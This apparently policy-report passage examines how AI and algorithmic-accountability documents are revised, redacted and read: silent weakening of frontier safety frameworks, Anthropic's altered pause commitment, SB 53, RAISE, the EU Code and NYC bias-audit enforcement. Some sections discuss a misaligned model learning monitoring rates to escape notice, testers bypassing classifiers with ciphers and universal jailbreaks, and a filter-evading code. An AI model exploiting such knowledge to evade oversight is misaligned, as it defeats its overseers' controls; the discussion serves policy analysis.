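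For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. He also recorded new commitments. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result, but not if it only rewords the commitment at the same strength.

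The last step was to ask whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change and its direction. These are three of the resulting codes:

| Change | Developer's account | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for models that cross its high-risk threshold | The changelog gave the old rule and the new one | Announced |
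| Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve | The changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" without giving the direction | Partially announced |
| OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling external research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | None of the twelve changelog items mentioned it | Silent |

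The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Zhu calculated it in two ways:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's 2026 revision contained 21 material changes. Microsoft announced 3 of them, partially announced 5 and did not announce the other 13. The unannounced share is therefore 62 per cent, or 86 per cent if partially announced changes are counted as unannounced.

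The result depends on how the coder divides the text. If a changelog announces two changes and omits a third, the omission rate is 33 per cent. If the coder splits the omitted passage into three commitments, the rate becomes three out of five, or 60 per cent. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the overall strict rate fell from 64 to 49 per cent and the lenient rate from 30 to 20 per cent.

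### What the developers left out

Developers published an account for eight of the twelve revisions:

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
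| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | | **392** | **64%** | **30%** |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so they have no rate. For about a third of the 392 changes, the developer mentioned the kind of commitment that had changed and left readers to work out the rest. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. One of those definitions had previously described AI progress as substantially accelerating, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number.

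Itemised changelogs did only slightly better than narrative accounts, and with so few revisions the difference could be due to chance. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion, did much better. Zhu traced one in full, for a small Anthropic revision with five material changes. The redline marked all five, while the company's written summaries left two unidentified on the strict standard. Readers of the redline still had to work out the direction of some changes themselves.

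Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 per cent, weakened or removed the commitment or moved it elsewhere. That percentage leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If the additions are included, the 230 changes make up 48 per cent of the total. Zhu also coded a change as a weakening if it went in both directions at once, and without those cases the 75 per cent falls to 70. Developers therefore usually loosened an existing commitment when they changed it, but they also often added new ones.

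On the strict standard, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent. Developers therefore seem to mention the two kinds of change about equally often, but are less likely to make clear that a change is a weakening. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they have added. The statistical test also treats each change as independent, although changes in the same revision share a changelog. The pattern holds in seven of the eight revisions, but OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings and Anthropic's 2026 revision only four.

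The coding needs an independent check. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability tests. No other person coded any of the changes. The models' codes closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and on their direction. But two other Claude models scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a change had been announced, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers customarily require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

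Most of these disagreements were about what counts as partially announced. The strict rate held up better when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, moving only from 67 to 64 per cent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30. Another reason to have people repeat the work is that Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote the two revisions that supplied 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has published the documents and coding sheets they would need. Even if they confirmed the rate, there would be nothing to compare it with, because nobody has measured other regulated documents in the same way.

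### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has the most material changes of any revision in the study. Earlier versions required a set of safeguards for each level of model capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

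Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could, for instance, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind.

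Anthropic's main argument is that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

- **Its thresholds had proved ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished.
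- **Governments had moved slowly**, and had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety.
- **One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone.** A RAND report had called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

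The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the new policy as a broken promise, and that some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worth nothing. The objection has force because a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, and the new policy no longer requires a delay in that situation. Anthropic's own account also offers some support for firm commitments. The company says the old policy pushed it to build better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, though it expects its public goals to create similar pressure.

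The disagreement is mostly about what would happen if Anthropic paused. If competitors continued at full speed, the company might achieve little and lose its influence. If a pause would persuade a government or a rival to act, Anthropic gave up something valuable by dropping the commitment. Nobody has tested either prediction. Other developers also tie their safeguards to those of competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 allows risk relative to competitors to inform release decisions. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards fall across the industry.

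Anthropic openly announced the 2026 change to its pause commitment, and Zhu codes it as announced. He codes an earlier loosening as silent. In 2023 the company promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures. In 2024 it replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce interim risk while it put the missing safeguards in place, and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of its changes. The changelog described the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards as still in force. Anthropic could argue that the interim measures were adequate safeguards, which shows how much the coding relies on interpretation.

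### The framework that the law covers

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. It is separate from the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic described as voluntary. The two documents overlap but cover different risks. The compliance framework includes cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for example, while Anthropic lists chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research as the subjects of the voluntary policy's thresholds.

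When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it dropped its broader promise to pause from a document that it treats as outside the statute, and publicly explained the change. If the document is outside the statute, SB 53 did not require that explanation. A regulator might disagree that it is outside, because the statute defines a framework by its contents and a company's label may not be decisive. Either way, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

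Keeping two documents also complicates Zhu's figures. He compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect and found strict rates of 60 and 67 per cent, which gives no sign that the duty to justify changes made accounts more complete. But the later group includes Anthropic's voluntary policy, and he compared only eight revisions in all. Zhu also groups commitments that moved to another document with those that became weaker, although a promise that moves from a voluntary policy to a compliance framework may become easier to enforce. Anthropic's commitment to audit its security moved this way and lost much of its detail. There were only eight such moves, so they barely affect the totals.

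Outsiders can follow changes to the voluntary policy more easily than changes to the compliance framework. Anthropic (2026) keeps old versions of the voluntary policy online and has published redlines for most of its recent revisions, though not for version 3.0. The compliance framework had gone through four versions by July 2026, and Zhu found that the first three were no longer on the company's portal. The framework's changelog records that in March the company revised its risk tiers in all four categories to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't tell from this entry whether the tiers became stricter, and they can't compare the texts to find out. Section 22757.12 does not require a company to keep old versions online.

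### Reasons for a change and lists of changes

Some early commitments deserved to be changed. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a round of evaluations every three months. After finishing one round three days late, the company concluded that the schedule was making teams rush tests they should have been improving, and it extended the interval to six months. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer between current models and dangerous capabilities, but the company's methods could not measure that buffer with confidence. A law that froze the policy's original text would have kept both requirements in place. Fixed commitments also do more harm as models change, because a company may spend its effort on outdated risks.

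These are good reasons to let developers revise their frameworks, but every revision should still appear in the changelog. In its 2024 changelog, Anthropic gave the old and new intervals and explained the change, so readers could judge whether the company had fixed a bad rule or given itself more time. Stelling and colleagues similarly point out that, without changelogs and justifications, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

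Readers need a list of changes to know which ones require a reason, and a justification to judge the reasons given. A company that writes only a justification chooses which changes to discuss. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 explained its new position on pausing at length, but on Zhu's count it omitted 27 of the 86 material changes, even by the lenient standard. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. There may have been a good reason for this, but a reader of the account would not have known to ask for it. If a company published only a list, readers could learn that it had dropped its outside evaluations, but not whether the evaluators had proved incompetent or had found something unwelcome.

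Zhu proposes that the law require both. A developer would list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers could check against the text. This should take little work, since the developer has both versions and software can mark the differences in seconds, although deciding which differences are material would take longer. A company could also hide an important change among hundreds of trivial ones. If a document has been completely rewritten, a redline may be nearly unreadable, so a list organised by commitment would be more useful.

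Where a list is published also matters. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped an early promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the previous one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the change when the company released Claude 4 Opus. The article was later corrected to note that a document linked from the version-history page discussed the change, although the page did not highlight it.

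A duty to list weakenings could also give developers another reason to make vague promises, which rarely need revising. Regulators can limit this effect by comparing how specific each company's framework is, as well as how it changes. The AI Office is well placed to do this because it receives every signatory's updates and could calculate Zhu's rate for each without any new law.

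## What is published, what is filed and what stays secret

The AI Office can compare a company's old and new frameworks because signatories send it both in full. Everyone else depends on what the law makes public. Legislators have given outsiders access to deployers' documents in four ways, and the way they choose largely determines who can notice a poor document.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can spot a poor document |
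|---|---|---|
| Published in full or in part | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment; New York City's bias audits | Anyone who finds it and understands it |
| Filed as a summary | California's privacy risk assessments | The privacy agency, if it asks for the full version |
| Produced on request | Colorado's 2024 Act; Virginia's privacy law | The attorney general, if something prompts a request |
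| Kept by the organisation | Most GDPR assessments | The organisation's own staff, or a regulator that investigates |

Canadian departments put their completed forms online, so critics could see that the employment insurance programme had pasted one paragraph into six answers, but they could not check the claim that its model was 90 per cent accurate. Employers in New York City publish less. Their audit summaries give selection rates and impact ratios, so readers can recalculate the ratios from the rates but can't check the rates against the applicants' records.

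California's privacy agency will receive an attestation and a summary. A business that assessed its processing carelessly can file much the same attestation as one that did so carefully. The agency can demand full assessments, but the summaries give it little help in choosing which ones.

Colorado's 2024 Act would have let the attorney general require a deployer to hand over an impact assessment within 90 days, but the public could not have obtained it through the state's open records law. Virginia's privacy law lets the attorney general demand a data protection assessment relevant to an investigation, and also keeps it confidential. If officials wait until they have grounds to suspect a company, they may never request its assessment, because the assessment is often the document that would have given them those grounds. Colorado's attorney general could have picked deployers at random instead,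 but if the office had requested 50 assessments a year from 5,000 deployers, each deployer would have had only a 1 per cent chance of a request in any year.

Under the GDPR, an organisation keeps its own assessment, but it must consult the regulator before it starts processing personal data if the assessment indicates that a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards. An organisation that underestimates the risk therefore avoids the consultation, so the regulator may be least likely to see the worst assessments.

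### What readers did with published documents

Local Law 144 relies on job seekers to use published documents. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the theory is that an applicant sees that an employer uses an automated tool, reads the audit and learns whether the tool is likely to be biased against her. Applicants' choices are then supposed to push employers towards less biased software.

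The Cornell students who searched for these documents mostly found the work difficult, slow and frustrating. Some employers had put the audit in their website's footer, and others in FAQs, a drop-down menu or a downloadable file. A job seeker who spent half an hour, the students' limit, on each of 40 employers would need 20 hours and would find nothing at most of them. Consumer Reports concludes that laws like this create work for consumers, and that businesses feel no pressure when consumers don't do it.

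The study tested whether people could find the documents, not what they would do with them. Applicants who found an audit might still have ignored it. An impact ratio of 0.75 for women describes past applicants as a group, and a woman who needs the job will probably apply anyway.

The researchers propose that employers upload audits to a central database in a consistent format. This would help applicants a little, but it would be more useful to regulators, journalists and researchers, who could compare hundreds of audits and look for tools that perform badly at several companies.

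In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain more generally why disclosure laws disappoint, identifying three gaps in the case of training data. A specification gap is a mismatch between a law's purpose and what it requires companies to disclose. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material, but a novelist can't learn from that whether her book is among them. An enforcement gap exists when nobody can ensure that a disclosure is accurate. Testing the model may not help the novelist, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. An outcome gap remains if companies disclose what the law requires and carry on as before.

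This argument rests mostly on earlier research, including a study of 18 disclosure policies by Fung and colleagues, which found that public disclosures often failed or backfired. It doesn't measure the effect of any AI law, but the three gaps help separate the problems in New York City. A central database would make audits easier to find, but it would not establish which employers must have one or make anyone replace a biased tool.

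Frontier developers' documents are much easier to find than bias audits because they come from a few well-known companies. Their readers also include specialists, such as Zhu and SaferAI's researchers, who have days to spend on them. Job seekers' failure to use bias audits is therefore weak evidence that nobody will use safety frameworks.

Specialist readers don't close the other gaps. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could neither see OpenAI's evidence nor make the company change course. Publication also works only while someone funds the reading. If a few small non-profits do most of it, losing one or two could leave a published framework almost as unexamined as a filed one.

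### Redaction in California and New York

Developers initially decide what these readers see. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which plans to release its model in September 2027, finds a weakness in July in the filter that should block requests for help with dangerous pathogens. Testers make 1,000 attempts to get past the filter, using many different disguises, and 12 succeed. All 12 use the same unusual code, which the testers tried 15 times. The company's framework required this test, so its transparency report must summarise the assessment and the results.

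Under California law, the company may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The code clearly qualifies on grounds of public safety. Redacting the number of failures is harder to justify, because possible embarrassment to the company is not a permitted ground.

The company must then describe what kind of information it redacted and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For example, it might write that it removed the method testers used to evade a filter because others could copy it. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

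SB 53 does not require the company to send the state the information it redacts. Nobody approves redactions in advance, and an official who doubts one initially sees only the public version. The attorney general could probably obtain the original in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would need some other reason to begin one. So although California requires publication, its approach shares the main weakness of documents that regulators see only on request.

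A company can also withhold a result without redacting anything. It has to publish only summaries, and if its summary omits the 12 failures, readers see no redaction to ask about. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat. A claim that the filter "reliably blocks" dangerous requests might breach the ban, but a statement that the company tested the filter and judged the remaining risk acceptable would be much harder to challenge. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to measure how much a company withholds.

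Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. The California Legislature exempted both from the Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents. Its stated reason is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some passages, but the exemption covers whole documents, including the harmless parts.

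The Office's annual, anonymised report on incidents may not reveal much, because the law covers so few companies. If the Office reviews two incidents in a year, it may have to leave out most of what happened to keep the companies anonymous. SB 53 doesn't require any public account of the internal-use summaries. It expressly lets the Office pass incident reports to the legislature and the governor, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The Office must also limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

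The amended RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to explain and the same five-year retention period. It exempts the same two kinds of filing from the state's freedom of information law. In a few places it goes further than California:

- A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a Californian one need only describe how the developer "approaches" it.
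- New York's office can share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general.
- Its annual report, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates from January 2028, can include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could therefore describe patterns in the internal-use summaries without naming companies.

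New York's amendment replaced a stronger arrangement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature passed, would have given the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access on request to each developer's safety protocol, an earlier name for the framework. The developer could have redacted only what federal law required. While the model was in use and for five years afterwards, the developer would also have had to keep enough detail about its tests for a third party to repeat them. The ban on misleading statements would have covered knowing omissions, so it might have applied to a summary that left out the 12 failures.

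None of this is in the amended Act. The new office may make a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but the Act doesn't specify whether the office could demand unredacted copies.

### Full reports for the AI Office

In the EU, the regulator is the main reader of these documents. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a signatory gives the AI Office its framework unredacted. The signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. The signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

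In the example, the AI Office would learn how often the filter failed and which code got past it. It would also receive at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials wouldn't have to rely entirely on the company's interpretation of the results. On request, they could obtain detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, which the company must keep for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

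European citizens may receive no documentation, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Signatories can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken a safeguard. They don't have to publish a summary for a model if it counts as similarly safe to a reference model, or safer.

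Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain. A critic writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies, which can claim trade secrecy on little evidence, while regulators must meet a high threshold to disclose information. This matters less for the AI Office, which signatories have agreed to give the full text, than for researchers and journalists, who would have to persuade the Office to release something they have never seen.

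California's rules partly compensate, because a researcher in Paris can read the framework that a company published to comply with SB 53 even if the company publishes no summary in Europe. But the two sets of documents need not match, and information missing from the public version may appear in the one the AI Office holds.

### The security case for secrecy

An employer that publishes a hiring tool's impact ratio may fear a lawsuit, and an applicant who knew how the tool scored CVs might tailor hers, but nobody could use the ratio to injure a third party. A frontier developer's test results can be more dangerous to publish because they can contain something close to instructions for misuse. In the example, a malicious user who knew the code would get past the filter about 80 per cent of the time, and the company could not withdraw the code once people had copied it.

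A frontier developer may also have to worry that its own model could use information about safeguards to evade them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) raise this risk in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* for misaligned models, meaning those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The risk doesn't arise with a hiring tool that only scores applications, because it can't read its own bias audit and change its behaviour.

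These risks justify withholding some details, but companies can often do so without hiding the conclusions. Under tiered access, the public gets an outline while regulators and trusted evaluators get the rest. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A description of training methods generally won't reveal a specific weakness, but a description of a monitoring system might.

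Tiered access would work well for the filter. The company could publish the failure rate of 1.2 per cent and redact the code. An attacker who tried disguises in roughly the same mix as the testers would then need 83 attempts on average to get through, and the company might notice and close the account long before that. With the code, one or two attempts would usually be enough. Redacting it would therefore preserve most of the protection, and the public would still learn that the filter sometimes fails.

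Shen and colleagues describe a similar compromise for training data. A novelist could submit her book and learn only whether the developer had trained on it, while the rest of the dataset stayed secret. A developer could likewise state whether a model had crossed a danger threshold without explaining how testers got it to do so.

Information about governance is usually even safer to publish. An attacker gains little from learning which executive can delay a release, or whether the board received the test results. A company might call some of its procedures trade secrets, but it would struggle to argue that publishing them endangered anyone.

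Negative results are harder to publish when the company hasn't fixed the problem, because even disclosing that a filter has a flaw encourages people to look for it. The company could delay publication until it has repaired the filter, as software companies commonly do with security flaws, but someone outside the company should know in the meantime. Under the EU's rules, the AI Office fills that role, but California's rules for transparency reports don't assign it to anyone.

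The same detail can help an attacker and show that a safeguard is weak. Suppose a company uses a second model to check its staff's AI coding sessions, but checks only one session in ten. If it says only "we monitor internal use", readers will probably imagine something stronger. But a dishonest employee or a misaligned model could learn from the true rate that it would probably escape notice. Tiered access can give the rate to a regulator, but the public still can't see it and has to rely on the regulator to understand it and act on it.

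Testers with private access have found faults. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect prohibited content. The testers found several ways round them, including ciphers and universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. David Rein of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. SB 53 doesn't require a company to allow either kind of test. These examples also don't show that the public later received a fair account of the findings.

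### What companies could publish about internal use

The conflict between security and openness is sharpest for models that developers use internally. Outsiders can at least test a released model, but for an unreleased one they depend almost entirely on what the company discloses. In California and New York, the documents written specifically about internal use are confidential.

Charnock and colleagues, who work at MATS Research in Berkeley, drew up 15 questions that developers should answer about such models. They define the models by the work they do, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A model that is also on sale to customers therefore counts if the developer uses it for these tasks. For each subject, they suggest how a company could divide the information:

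| Subject | Could be public | For regulators or trusted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on relevant benchmarks; after a short delay, how the model is related to released models | Detailed figures on computing power, if a summary would reveal too much |
| Use | Kinds of task, such as coding or generating training data | The specific training pipelines the model works in, and how much autonomy it has |
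| Safety mitigations | Alignment practices; a general account of safeguards | Designs of particular monitors and classifiers |
| Governance | How the company handles warning signs, and how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Some companies have published information of this kind. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. Anthropic disclosed that staff who used its Claude Mythos Preview model reported becoming four times as productive on average. It also disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before using it widely inside the company. Readers can ask whether 24 hours was long enough, and it's hard to see how knowing the length of the test helps an attacker. These examples undermine any claim that the whole subject has to stay secret, though companies choose which facts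 to volunteer.

Charnock and colleagues single out four questions that they think offer large benefits at little cost or risk:

1. What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
2. How do the internal models' capabilities broadly differ from those of public models?
3. What safety mitigations are in place?
4. What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what methods?

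The answer to the last question could be particularly informative. If the proportion fell from 90 to 40 per cent in a year, readers would know that people were checking much less of the work that goes into the next model, but an attacker would not learn which changes had escaped review. Questions about monitoring and mitigations require more care, since a useful answer could expose a weak safeguard.

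Another objection to publishing, besides security, is that a company revealing a large shift of computing power towards internal research might prompt competitors to accelerate their own. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only normalised or general figures or, if even those would intensify a race, giving the numbers only to regulators. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. Companies could base the public version on the quarterly summaries they must already submit to California and New York, with sensitive passages removed.

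This would take little extra writing if the summaries contained the right information. But each company decides what to assess, so a summary could omit the proportion of changes that people reviewed. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of collecting such figures. They base their judgement that companies can manage most disclosure risks on existing practice and precedents from other industries, not on studies of what attackers do with published reports. They also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers.

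Companies may also examine themselves less closely if they expect to publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping some outside reviews confidential to make companies more willing to cooperate. That would probably produce franker reviews, but it would also protect companies from embarrassment, and SB 53 does not accept embarrassment as a reason for redacting a published document.

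Requiring companies to publish a few specific facts would make this problem less likely than requiring them to publish the results of any review they choose to conduct. A company that has to state the share of its pipeline changes that a person reviewed can't avoid the question by cancelling a review. If it doesn't know the share, it has to say so, and readers learn something about how closely it supervises its models.

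## Whether regulators can read what they receive

If a company reports that people reviewed 40 per cent of the changes to its training pipeline, an official has to know whether 40 per cent is low. Reading documents in this way is only part of a regulator's work, which has five steps:

1. receiving the documents that the law requires;
2. noticing when one is missing;
3. understanding what a document claims;
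4. checking whether the claim is true;
5. acting on the result.

Failures at different steps compound. If an agency opens half of the defective documents, recognises the defect in half of those, and acts on half of the defects it recognises, it will deal with only one defective document in eight. Hiring enough lawyers to act on every defect it recognises would raise that only to one in four.

### The Comptroller's audit of New York City

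New York City has the most detailed record of how a regulator handled documents about AI. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the department's system "ineffective".

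Employers post their bias audits on their own websites and don't file them with the city, so the department relied mainly on complaints. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few. An IT vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number at two in two years.

The auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's hotline, with trial complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The vendor's post reports 12 calls, of which three got through. With so few calls, the true share that fails to reach the department could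 plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 95 per cent.

Complaints were rare even after accounting for misrouted calls. If the department received two complaints and three-quarters of all complaints were misrouted, people made only about eight in two years, in a city of more than eight million. Most applicants probably never knew they had grounds to complain. An applicant often can't tell that software scored her, and even the trained searchers in *Null Compliance* couldn't tell whether a missing audit was a breach. The department had done little to publicise the law and had not looked into why so few people complained.

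The department also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public postings. Timko and Schmidt add that the department rarely took enforcement action and didn't check whether companies had fixed their problems.

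### What the detection figures mean

If the department's one finding was among the auditors' 17, the department detected about 6 per cent of the known problems. This figure is uncertain. Nobody has confirmed that all 17 were real violations, and if only eight were, including the department's, the rate would be 12.5 per cent. If the auditors missed some violations, the rate would be lower. Even if all 17 were real and independent of each other, a department with a true detection rate as high as 29 per cent could plausibly have found only one by chance.

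A statistical method called capture–recapture can sometimes estimate how many problems two reviewers both missed. It estimates the total number of problems by multiplying the two reviewers' counts and dividing by the number of problems both found. The department's single finding is too little to support an estimate. If the auditors also found that problem, the estimated total is 1 × 17 ÷ 1, or 17. If they didn't, the divisor is zero and the total can't be calculated.

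The figures also don't show how many of the 32 companies may have broken the law. The 17 potential violations could involve 17 companies or only a few.

The biggest limitation is the choice of companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, all 32 came from lists of employers that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found to have published bias audits. The comparison therefore measures how well the department recognised defects in documents that others had located. It does not cover employers that published nothing, which the department could hardly have found except through a complaint.

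Within that limit, the evidence that the department read poorly is strong. At least 15 of the 17 problems the auditors reported would have to be mistaken for the department to have caught half of the real ones.

### Why the department missed so much

Lack of expertise and money is part of the explanation. Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". The city administration that passed the law had given the department no new resources to fill the gap.

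By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public reports, covering 116 bias audits. At two hours per report, one official could have read them all in 11 working days, so the number of documents can't have been the problem.

The department had also written an enforcement workbook for these reviews and arranged for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to provide technical advice. DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when it decided whether companies had broken the law. A shortage of expertise within the department therefore doesn't fully explain the result. The department also had no routine that required officials to follow the workbook or consult the experts.

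In its reply to the audit, the department wrote that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is hard to believe given its own failure to spot problems. It also wrote that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor the annual renewal of audits, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

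However, the department declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the auditors' findings. The changes it accepted should help it read the documents it knows about, but an employer that publishes nothing will probably be about as hard to catch as before.

The department has more money and a more aggressive commissioner in 2026. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took the job early in the year. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In September Levine announced a Research and Analytics Division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports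 that he wants to enforce existing laws against technology companies. Local Law 144 is one of those laws.

The new division also has to cover pricing, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay, so its effect on bias audits is uncertain. One of its projects uses workers' own records instead of relying on company documents. Under a settlement over pay, the delivery company DoorDash must support a system through which workers send details of their trips directly to the department, where analysts can check them for underpayment.

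### The regulators of frontier developers

The agencies that supervise frontier developers differ greatly in what they know and what they can demand:

| Regulator | Staff and expertise | Funding | Main powers over documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Mainly disaster planning and response | State budget | Receives incident reports and internal-use summaries |
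| California's Attorney General | Mainly lawyers and investigators | State budget | Investigates and sues |
| New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The department's experience is in supervising banks and insurers | Fees on the developers it regulates | Receives reports and summaries; makes rules |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit | EU budget | Demands documents, evaluates models and requires changes |

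California gave a technical job to an emergency agency, much as New York City gave one to a consumer agency, and in both cases the officials' expertise lay elsewhere. The Office of Emergency Services has relevant experience planning for rare disasters and handling sensitive information, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the test data behind a summary or to examine a model. The statute also does not set a number of specialists or charge developers a fee to pay for them.

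The Office has started to build expertise. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* while at the University of Oxford, has since joined the Office, according to the author notes of Ziosi and colleagues. One specialist can improve an agency's judgement a good deal, but can't read every document from every developer closely.

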